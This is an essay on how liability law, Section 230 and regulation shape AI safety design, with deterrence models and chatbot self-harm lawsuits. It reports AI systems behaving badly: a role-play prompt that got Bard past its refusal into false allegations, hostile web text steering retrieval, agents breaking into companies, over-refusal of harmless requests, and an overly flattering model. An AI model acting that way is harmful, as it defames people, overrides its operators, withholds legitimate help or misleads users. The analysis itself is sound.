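# Can Liability Law Shape How AI Models Are Made Safe? Immunity, Liability and Rules for Specific Safeguards

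## How liability, immunity and regulation reach a model's design

A company that builds a chatbot has to decide what the program does when a user asks which crimes a named person has committed. The program can guess from patterns in its training data, look the person up and summarize what it finds, quote published sources without adding anything, or refuse to answer. Engineers weigh these options on accuracy, cost and usefulness, but each option also leaves the company with a different exposure, meaning what it should expect to pay because of lawsuits (the chance of paying times the amount). Liability law influences AI models mostly in this indirect way, by making some designs more expensive than others.

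### Four answers to one question

The most obvious legal risk comes from a model's guesses. A language model writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, so when its training data contain little about a person, it produces something plausible instead. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely described Lemley, a law professor, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes academic articles about them. Communicating a false and damaging statement about someone to a third party is defamation if the speaker had the state of mind the law requires.

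Robby Starbuck, an American political activist, is suing Google over statements of this kind. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 of them, including claims about a criminal conviction, an accusation of raping a minor and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of them are true. In July 2026 the judge let the case go ahead. The ruling is little indication of who will win, because Delaware law requires only that success be conceivable at this stage.

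Looking the person up helps, but only partly. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI search engines in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. The remaining errors can lead to legal action, as in a German case described on Techdirt's *liability* page. Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) had linked two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against it.

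A system that only quotes cannot make up a criminal accusation, and it gives the company its best argument that somebody else is responsible for the words. But it can still mislead, as when Google's search page once answered a question about what to do when someone has a seizure by quoting a website's list of things *not* to do.

Refusal is the safest of the four in court, because a program that makes no statement can't defame anyone. But it also withholds the true answer about Richard Nixon along with the false one about Lemley. Engineers call it over-refusal when a program refuses a harmless question that was worth answering. Over-refusal mainly harms users, who will rarely have a reason to sue.

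The wording of a user's request also affects whether a model's answer is defamatory. Henderson and colleagues imagine several prompts about a man named Brian Lee. An invented robbery is a false statement of fact if the user asks what crimes Lee has committed, but it is fiction if the user asks for a story about a robbery by someone of that name, and the company has then defamed no one. A request for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery falls between the two. A developer therefore can't remove the risk just by blocking certain sentences, because the system would have to distinguish between kinds of request.

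### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as its three purposes. Of these, deterrence is the one that bears on how a model is designed.

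Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury that the law recognizes. In a chatbot case, much of the argument would be about breach, which depends on what testing or filtering a reasonable developer would have done.

Strict liability makes the defendant pay without proof of carelessness. Its best-known form covers defective products, where the injured person must still prove the defect. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan rather than in one badly made copy, and plaintiffs often prove it by pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. Every known safeguard that an AI company leaves out is therefore possible evidence of a defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes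 how courts' adoption of strict liability, from the 1960s on, made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, and how many states limited recovery from the 1980s. Consumer advocates defended the stronger rules partly as an incentive to make safe products.

Some claims also require proof of what the defendant knew or intended (*mens rea*). A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For a private person, negligence about the truth can be enough. A model has no knowledge or intent in the legal sense, so a court has to look at what the company knew. The court must then decide whether the company had to know about the particular accusation against the plaintiff, or only that its model sometimes invents accusations. Henderson and colleagues think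 courts will probably require knowledge of the particular accusation when the plaintiff is a public figure. Starbuck's complaint seems designed to show such knowledge. He alleges that he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and wrote to it again in July and August 2025.

Immunity and safe harbors both protect companies from liability. Immunity bars a lawsuit regardless of how carefully the company acted. A safe harbor protects a company only if it meets stated conditions, which can include specific safeguards.

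All of this operates through lawsuits after someone has suffered harm, but a legislature or agency can also set requirements in advance. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, gives the example of California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis, make certain disclosures and keep sexually explicit content away from minors. An operator can break such a rule before anyone gets hurt. The rule gives engineers less freedom than the threat of a lawsuit does, but they know in advance what to build instead of learning later whether a jury finds their choice good enough.

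### Section 230

The most important immunity in this field comes from Section 230, part of a 1996 US statute. Under its central provision, (c)(1), no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Provision (c)(2) protects a service from civil liability when it removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

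Congress wrote this with a design incentive in mind. Courts had held services liable for users' posts because those services had removed some other offensive posts, which made it safer to remove nothing.

Section 230 protects a service only for information provided by "another" party, and it is unclear when a chatbot's output qualifies. Anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing a piece of information counts as its provider, and many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a housing site, Roommates.com. The site was protected for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence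 of children. A model looks more like the search system when it invents a robbery and more like the text box when it reproduces a newspaper's sentence.

According to Tran, no company had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text by April 2026. OpenAI defeated a radio host's defamation suit on ordinary defamation grounds, and Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case concern damages, publication and actual malice. Tran explains this as a tactical choice, because a company that invokes the statute risks a ruling that strips away its other protections too. The companies may also simply expect to lose that argument. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content.

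Even where Section 230 applies, it may protect less than the word "immunity" suggests. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled on thousands of lawsuits that accuse Meta of designing its social networks to be addictive. Its opinion, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (published on FindLaw), holds that Section 230 is a defense to liability and gives no immunity from being sued. A defendant denied immunity from suit may appeal at once, because the immunity is lost if a trial wrongly goes ahead. Meta has only a defense to liability, so it must wait until after judgment to appeal. A company in that position can win in the end and still pay for years of litigation. The digital-rights group EFF objects that services will respond by taking down users' speech at the first spurious threat, or by filtering it in advance.

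### Where a developer can intervene

How the developer made the model affects whether its words came from someone else, whether the company knew of a danger and whether a safer design was feasible. There are four main places to intervene.

The first is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. There is too much text to check by hand, and C4, a widely used collection, included pages from a site that encourages suicide. Developers filter such collections automatically, but the model still absorbs much of what is wrong or harmful in them. It also tends to answer whatever it is asked, because it has only learned to continue a text plausibly.

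Human feedback training comes next. Contractors write good answers to anywhere from a few thousand to a few million sample instructions, and the developer trains the model on those answers. Raters then score the model's own replies, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. This process teaches a chatbot to decline dangerous requests or to add that it isn't a lawyer. But because it makes a model better at following instructions, it also makes the model better at following harmful ones. Henderson and colleagues note that it also makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. Some developers automate part of the work by having a model criticize and rewrite its answers according to a written policy, then training on the rewrites.

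None of this training is fully reliable. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer when asked what Henderson was accused of. But when the question began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, including quotations.

Retrieval happens later, when the model is used. Software searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer is not guaranteed to match the documents, and a hostile website can include text that changes how the model behaves.

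Finally, developers can add filters at the point of use. A second program can screen each answer for content such as threats or instructions for self-harm and block it before the user sees it. The developer can also have the model check and revise its own draft, though each extra round takes more computing time and makes the user wait longer.

Pretraining text and retrieved documents come mostly from outsiders, whereas the company pays for and directs the examples in human feedback training. Henderson's summary of the research, Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), raises the odd possibility that the more a company shapes what its model says, the weaker its claim to Section 230 immunity may become.

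### The case for targeted rules

Henderson and colleagues build a general argument from details like these, starting with the claim that the prospect of liability or immunity will guide engineering teams, and years of research, toward one system design or another. They support this claim by reasoning from legal doctrine to what a rational company would do. They do not measure what companies did, so the size of the effect remains open here.

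They then argue that both of the broad rules a court might adopt would encourage bad design choices. Blanket immunity suits models poorly because they produce new content, and it would leave companies with little legal reason to prevent harm. Under blanket liability, companies would face some risk of a lawsuit however much they spent, because no safeguard works every time, and some of the cheapest ways to reduce that risk make the product worse. For example, a developer worried about defamation could train a model to say only pleasant things about people, which is far easier than making it accurate.

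The paper concludes that the law should take account of how models work and "encourage targeted investments into technical mechanisms" that make them safer and more trustworthy, for instance through a safe harbor for companies that follow best practices. This step could fail even if the first two are right, because it requires a court, agency or legislature that can tell which mechanisms work, and the paper's own survey of them reports many mixed results.

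The paper also covers only harms from speech: defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and words that lead to injury or death. It largely sets aside product liability, noting that courts had not applied it to pure speech. Plaintiffs have since pressed them to. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of chatbot conversations argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Tran explains that calling it a product gets around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects speech. The judge remarked that the company had failed to explain why a language model's output is speech, but this was an early ruling and not a final finding of a defect. In Florida, OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable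 For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one.

The other large omission is agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as running code or using websites. Henderson and colleagues mention an agent that might write and spread malware, but set this aside as conduct rather than speech. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. That August, the Ninth Circuit came close to addressing who is responsible. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", never the software, which leaves open which person that is.

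## How much safety a given level of liability pays for

Economists have a standard model of how lawsuits affect a company's spending on safety. They developed it for harms such as car accidents, dog bites and exploding water heaters, but it applies to chatbots with little change. The model shows why too little liability leaves a product too dangerous, and also why a company can spend too much on safety. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a full account of the model.

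### The accident model

Accidents cost society in two ways. A company spends money on preventing them, and people suffer harm from the ones that happen anyway. Call the spending x, the probability of an accident p(x), and the harm from one accident H. The probability falls as spending rises. The best level of spending for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)H.

This level usually leaves some risk, because past a certain point another dollar of safety prevents less than a dollar of harm.

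The company has a different sum to minimize, since it pays for harm only when a lawsuit makes it pay. If it expects to pay k times the expected harm, it minimizes

x + k·p(x)H.

The second term is the company's exposure. When k equals one, the two sums are the same, so a company that cares only about its own money chooses the level of safety that is best for everyone.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $500 million accident. The probability of the accident is 0.2/(1+x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars, so it is 20% with no spending, 10% after the first million and 2% after nine. These numbers are illustrative. Expected harm is then 100/(1+x) million dollars. Spending should rise until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens when 100/(1+x)² = 1, or x = 9. A company that expects to pay k times the harm it causes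 stops where 1+x = 10√k.

| k | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (immunity) | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 1/4 | $4 million | $20 million | $24 million | $9 million |
| 1 | $9 million | $10 million | $19 million | $19 million |
| 4 | $19 million | $5 million | $24 million | $39 million |

Economists call it under-deterrence when k is too low and over-deterrence when k is too high. Here a k of 1/4 and a k of 4 both cost society $5 million more than necessary. At 1/4 the extra cost comes from accidents, and at 4 it comes from precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The accident rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether liability is at the right level. The company with a k of 4 has half the expected harm of the company with a k of 1, but the total cost to society is higher.

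Moderate mistakes are cheap in this example. If k is half or double what it should be, the total rises only from $19 million to about $20.2 million. Immunity is much more expensive, at $100 million. The exact match between the totals for 1/4 and 4 comes from the curve I assumed for p(x)—

and would disappear with a different one.

The zero in the first row also depends on lawsuits being the company's only reason to care about safety. Shavell shows that well-informed customers can supply another. In his example, a product costs $10 to make, and spending $2 on care cuts the buyer's expected losses from $9 to $3. With no liability at all, a buyer who knows this sees a true price of $19 for the careless version and $15 for the careful one, so the careless maker loses its customers. Most buyers of complicated products can't make that comparison, however, and people whom a chatbot defames may never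 have used it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews later models and concludes that market pressure does much more to protect customers than to protect strangers. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

### What moves k away from one

Often k is below one because some victims can't trace their harm to the developer, don't sue, or don't recover their full losses. Suppose that half of a model's victims can trace their harm to the developer, and that half of those sue and recover their full losses. Then k is 1/4. Tracing is difficult for some of the harms that people worry about most. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email will rarely find out which model wrote it, if any did. Many people with small losses won't sue because a lawsuit would cost them more than they could win.

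A company may also have too little money to pay damages. Economists long treated this as the same problem as escaping detection, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose treating the two separately. The distinction matters because courts can make up for victims who never sue by awarding more to those who do, but a larger award doesn't further deter a company that already can't pay the smaller one.

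Courts can push k above one by blaming a company for harm it didn't cause or by awarding more than the harm, as with punitive damages. Mistaken verdicts increase safety spending, though, only if better safety would make them less likely. Suppose the developer in the example expects to lose $10 million to baseless claims whatever it does. It still spends $9 million on safety, because spending another million would save it no more than before. But offering the product now costs it $29 million instead of $19 million, so it may decide not to offer it.

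This weakens one part of Henderson and colleagues' argument against blanket liability. In the model, a developer does not become too cautious merely because it could still be sued after taking every reasonable precaution. With k at one, the developer still expects to pay $10 million in damages after taking the best precautions, but it adds no further safety because that would cost more than it saved. Over-deterrence requires something else, such as inflated damages or a safeguard whose costs fall on users.

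### Negligence and strict liability

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the company would pay only if it took less care than the court requires. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the loss times its size. In the example, a court applying the formula would require the ninth million dollars of safety spending, which prevents about $1.1 million of expected harm, but not the tenth, which prevents about $0.9 million.

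If courts get this right, the developer spends $9 million under either rule. The remaining $10 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

Under strict liability, a court needs to know how much harm the company caused, while under negligence it also has to find out what the company did and decide what it should have done. Shavell thinks this is especially hard with product design and research, where the evidence is technical and often old. Courts may ignore some kinds of care altogether when they judge negligence. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no court can reconstruct. Negligence therefore gives drivers no legal reason to check it more often, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to take any precaution that is worth the money or effort.

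Despite the label "strict liability," Shavell points out that American courts effectively use negligence for product design and warnings, because they ask whether a safer version was possible at reasonable cost. So a plaintiff who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product may still have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have built.

Companies often comply even when a court requires too much safety spending. A developer that knew the court would require $15 million would spend it, because being negligent and paying for accidents would cost at least $19 million in total. If the court required more than $19 million, the developer would instead spend $9 million on safety and accept the lawsuits.

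The choice between the two rules also affects how much people use a product. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the distinction between how carefully someone does a risky activity and how much of it they do. Shavell's later book illustrates it with a product that costs $10 to make, plus $2 for care, and still causes $3 of expected harm to strangers per unit. Under strict liability, the maker also pays for that harm, so competition sets the price at $15. Under negligence, a careful maker pays no damages, so the price is $12, and a customer who values the product at $13 buys it even though making and using it costs society $15.

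Courts almost never correct for this, because they would have to decide how much of a product a company ought to sell. An AI developer could meet the standard of care in every conversation and still cause ten times as much harm by serving ten times as many people. It could also move the same model into riskier work. The problem is larger when more danger remains despite good safeguards. This is one reason the law has traditionally reserved strict liability for activities like blasting, which stay dangerous even when done carefully.

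### Benefits the company does not collect

A company often earns much less than its product is worth to people, but the case for strict liability has so far assumed that the two are roughly equal. Suppose the developer's model would bring in $15 million before safety costs and damages, and give users another $30 million of value that they don't pay for. Under strict liability the developer expects costs of $19 million, so it cancels the release, and society loses a product worth $26 million more than it costs. Under negligence the developer's costs are $9 million, so it releases the model with the same safeguards.

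Reducing damages would also keep the product available, but it would be less safe. With k at 1/4, the company's expected cost is again $9 million. Only $4 million of that goes to safety, while under negligence all $9 million does.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer analyze a related case in which courts and regulators both make mistakes about whether a company should have taken a precaution. They find that it may be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits entirely when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that too few precautions could cause. This is probably the best economic argument for protecting AI companies from some lawsuits. But it depends on how much society benefits beyond what the companies themselves collect, and companies have an interest in exaggerating that amount. Some products also impose costs on outsiders that never reach a court, which weakens the argument for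 protection.

Users can also bear part of the cost of a safeguard. Suppose that for every million dollars the developer spends on stricter filtering, users lose another million because the model refuses harmless requests. If we count both costs, the best level of spending falls from $9 million to about $6.1 million. Unless enough annoyed users leave, a company that pays in full for accidents still spends $9 million because it doesn't bear the users' losses, so even a k of exactly one produces too much caution.

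### Vague standards

A developer today can't look up how much testing or filtering a court would consider reasonable. The court could be stricter or more lenient than expected, and Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that these two possibilities generally don't cancel out, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They returned to the subject the next year in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

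Uncertainty about how a court will rule has two opposite effects on how much care a company takes. A careless company might escape liability, which reduces its reason to take care. But each extra precaution also makes the company less likely to lose in court, and because losing usually means paying for the entire accident, the company has a reason to take more care than the law is meant to require. Calfee and Craswell find that either effect can be larger, even when the court's possible errors are evenly balanced around the right standard.

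Suppose the developer knows only that the court will require between $4 million and $14 million of safety spending, with every amount in that range equally likely. The average, $9 million, is the right amount to spend. But the developer does best by spending about $11.2 million, because the extra $2.2 million makes it much more likely to owe no damages. If half of the harm never leads to a claim, the developer will instead spend about $7.7 million under the same vague standard, which is too little.

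So vagueness could produce too much caution about harms whose victims are easy to identify, such as defamation, and too little about harms that are hard to trace. This prediction comes from the model, and nobody has measured the effect for AI developers.

Vagueness also complicates the traditional advice about damages, which is to double them if wrongdoers pay only half the time. In the first version of the example, a developer spending $9 million has an even chance of losing in court after an accident. Doubling the damages would push its spending to $14 million. To get it to spend $9 million, courts would instead have to cut damages by a third. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) also finds that the traditional formula generally fails under two of the penalty systems he compares.

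The effect of uncertainty also depends on how much a losing company has to pay. Calfee and Craswell show that if courts charged it only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused, uncertainty could lead to too little care but not too much. Liability would no longer jump when a company fell just short of the legal standard, so the extra incentive to take care would disappear. But an accident either happens or doesn't, and there is often no way to separate the part of the harm that carelessness caused, so courts often charge for all of it.

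Shavell's example of excessive caution comes from medicine. A doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because the test leaves a record that a court can check. Companies may dislike legal uncertainty enough to accept less favorable rules if those rules are clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, say it is no surprise that large corporations sometimes do this.

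### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused $30,000, since that is all they can lose. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

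In the running example, a developer with $125 million can lose at most a quarter of the $500 million an accident would cost, so under strict liability it spends $4 million on safety instead of $9 million. If it had less than $5 million, it would spend nothing on safety.

Shavell found that when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because taking enough care frees it from paying damages instead of just making payment less likely. A developer with $200 million would spend about $5.3 million on safety under strict liability. Under negligence it would spend the $9 million the standard requires, because ignoring the standard would cost it about $11.6 million in safety spending and expected damages. In this example, negligence produces the right level of care for any company with more than $125 million,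 a quarter of the accident's $500 million cost.

This result assumes that care takes effort but doesn't reduce the company's assets. If care costs money, a company near bankruptcy pays for it partly with money its victims would otherwise have received. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. But this discount on care is small when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 4%, a dollar of safety effectively costs the company about 96 cents.

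There is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including one on drilling, that found strong signs of it. Whether it applies to large AI companies depends on the size of the accident. Some developers, among the most valuable companies in the world, could pay for a $500 million accident many times over. Trout concludes that for companies with considerable assets, the problem only really matters for large catastrophes. A company able to pay $100 billion would have a k of up to one for almost any lawsuit brought so far against an AI developer, but no more than 1/10 for a disaster costing $1 trillion.

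A company's valuation can overstate what it could pay in damages. Much of a fast-growing AI company's value comes from expected future profits, and a serious accident could destroy that value before the victims collected anything. The owners would still lose the value of their shares, so they have a reason to avoid the accident. But they can't lose more than the company is worth, and a company can sometimes reduce what is at stake by moving assets into a separate firm. Smaller businesses that build products on someone else's model may be unable to pay damages even for fairly ordinary accidents.

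Liability's incentive is weakest for measures that make a catastrophe smaller. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which helps only in an accident that would already bankrupt the owner. By the same logic, a developer with $10 billion would pay no less in damages if a safeguard limited a disaster to $20 billion instead of $50 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

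### Liability compared with regulation

If lawsuits don't give companies enough incentive to be careful, a government can require precautions directly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

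Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than an agency does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It can also be cheaper to administer. Shavell (2012) notes that courts examine a company's care only after someone gets hurt, while regulators normally check compliance whether or not there is any harm. Regulation has the advantage when victims can't identify who harmed them or the company can't pay, since a required safeguard doesn't depend on a later lawsuit.

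AI has features of both cases. Developers know much more than regulators about how their models work. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather enough information to write good rules for such a fast-moving technology, and that general laws on fraud, contracts and injuries already cover most of what is needed. This is a serious objection to detailed rules. But even if regulators know little, liability still works poorly when a harm can't be traced or the company responsible is bankrupt and can't pay. Developers' advantage in knowledge may also be smaller than it looks for the most extreme risks, because they have no record of past catastrophes to learn from either.

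In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. In the example, a developer with a k of 1/4 spends $4 million on safety, for a total cost to society of $24 million. A rule requiring at least $7 million would lower the total to $19.5 million, even though the best amount is $9 million. Any minimum between $4 million and $19 million would improve on liability alone, so the regulator has considerable room for error. A minimum of $30 million would be worse than liability alone.

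### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that companies know their risks and respond to them sensibly. Trout argues that overconfident founders and a race for market share distort decisions at AI companies, and either could keep safety spending low even when k is one. Evidence from other industries is mixed, and Trout's review includes findings that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

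A larger limitation is that x combines all safety spending into one number. A regulator that wants $7 million of safety has to name the tests, filters or training methods to spend it on, and some of them may not work. Liability leaves that choice to the company, which will divide its money well only if it pays the same share of every kind of harm. For a chatbot, that share, k, might be close to one for a false accusation against a well-known person, close to zero for a fraudulent email that nobody can trace, and zero for a harmless question that the model refuses to answer. The company could then spend exactly $9 million and put most of it into preventing defamation, even if the same money would have prevented more harm from fraud.

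## What AI companies changed after they were sued

Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm are probably the best test so far of whether the threat of liability changes what companies build. Many of the harms AI can cause are hard to trace, but in these cases the victim's account usually holds a record of every message. The family still has to prove that the messages contributed to the death, which is much harder than proving what the chatbot wrote. Most of the suits are against OpenAI or Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app. Both companies have added safeguards since families first sued them, but they would have added some of those anyway.

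### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Within about a day, the company announced that it would make its models less likely to give minors sensitive or suggestive content, remind users in every chat that the character wasn't a real person, and notify them after an hour on the app. It had already added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line if they typed certain phrases. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for users under 18.

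In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), she rejected the company's First Amendment defense at that stage. She allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This makes a missing age check a clearer legal risk than any particular sentence the model writes.

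Character.AI made its biggest change in October 2025, when it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took full effect on November 25. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective.

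The changes of October 2024 came too soon after the suit for it to have prompted much of the engineering, although it may well have affected when the company announced them. Litigation is more likely to have prompted the ban on minors, which came a year after the first suit and five months after the ruling. It fits the economic theory, since it cut back the risky activity itself. But Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. The timing doesn't show which of these mattered most. The ban also took the app away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

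### What the Raines asked OpenAI to change

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that spring. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, often without offering crisis resources. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content.

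That last number especially helps the plaintiffs show that a safer design was feasible. If OpenAI's software was already detecting the danger, a safer design would mainly have had to act on those detections. The Raines asked the court to order such changes, including age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm. OpenAI's engineers could learn much more about what to build from these requests than from a general complaint that ChatGPT was dangerous.

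### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI had started making changes before the Raines sued. On August 4, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it introduced break reminders for long sessions and said it was developing better ways to detect distress. It acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable.

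On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes an important weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it could give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The filter that blocks harmful answers also sometimes underestimated their severity. OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls and was considering letting users name a trusted person to contact in a crisis.

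A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gave a schedule. Parental controls would arrive within a month, and OpenAI would soon start sending conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed safety rules more consistently. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen. This was important because paying users could still choose GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tried to replace with GPT-5 in August but restored within days when many of them objected.

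OpenAI launched parental controls at the end of September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The controls don't help a teenager whose parents never link an account.

Age prediction is meant to fill part of that gap. OpenAI announced it in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on September 16 and began releasing it on January 20, 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a separate model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the user's stated age. Accounts that seem to belong to minors, and those the system is unsure about, get extra protection against content such as depictions of self-harm and romantic role play. The safeguard also burdens adults whom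 it misclassifies, who can get full access back by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

Two later additions concern users of any age who are in danger. OpenAI extended its alerts to adults, who can name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

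### From an alleged defect to a different design

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs blamed it for harm even to people with no earlier mental health problems. Their lawyers petitioned for the California cases to be handled together. The petition, included with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), names five features that allegedly made users psychologically dependent on the chatbot, and OpenAI had already done something about each of them.

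| Feature the plaintiffs criticize | OpenAI's change | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging long exchanges | Reminders to take a break | August 4, 2025 |
| Flattery | New default model with less of it | August 2025, before the Raines sued |
| Memory of intimate details | Parents can turn memory off | September 2, 2025 |
| Constant availability | Parents can block certain hours | September 16, 2025 |
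| Human-like manner | Training to encourage real-world relationships | October 27, 2025 |

OpenAI announced every change in the table before this petition, so it can't have been working from it. The overlap may only mean that the company and the lawyers had noticed the same problems. The changes are also narrower than the complaints. For example, an adult who talks to ChatGPT all night gets a reminder to take a break, but nobody else can block access during those hours.

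Engineers can't always tell from a lawsuit how to change the feature it objects to. The plaintiffs objected to ChatGPT's memory, but making it remember less could also put users at risk. A chatbot that has forgotten a conversation about suicide may answer a dangerous question the next day because the question looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's safety summaries address this risk by adding a limited form of memory.

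Ending a conversation would stop the model from giving more harmful advice, but also from directing the user to sources of help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to keep talking, refuse dangerous details and recommend a crisis line. If a jury found this approach defective, it could award damages without deciding when a chatbot should end a conversation.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published the most detailed results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025, two months after the Raines sued. It compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models in three areas. The first column of results below shows failure rates calculated from OpenAI's automated scores.

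| Area | Failures in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 to new | Estimated drop in poor responses in actual use | Drop that clinicians found, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | About 80% | 42% |

These are large improvements, but the clinicians' ratings suggest some caution about their size. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that the original GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians should therefore have found a bigger improvement than the comparison with the earlier GPT-5 did, but they found a smaller one. The sets of conversations were different, which may explain part of this. The automated grader may also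 be more generous than a psychiatrist. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

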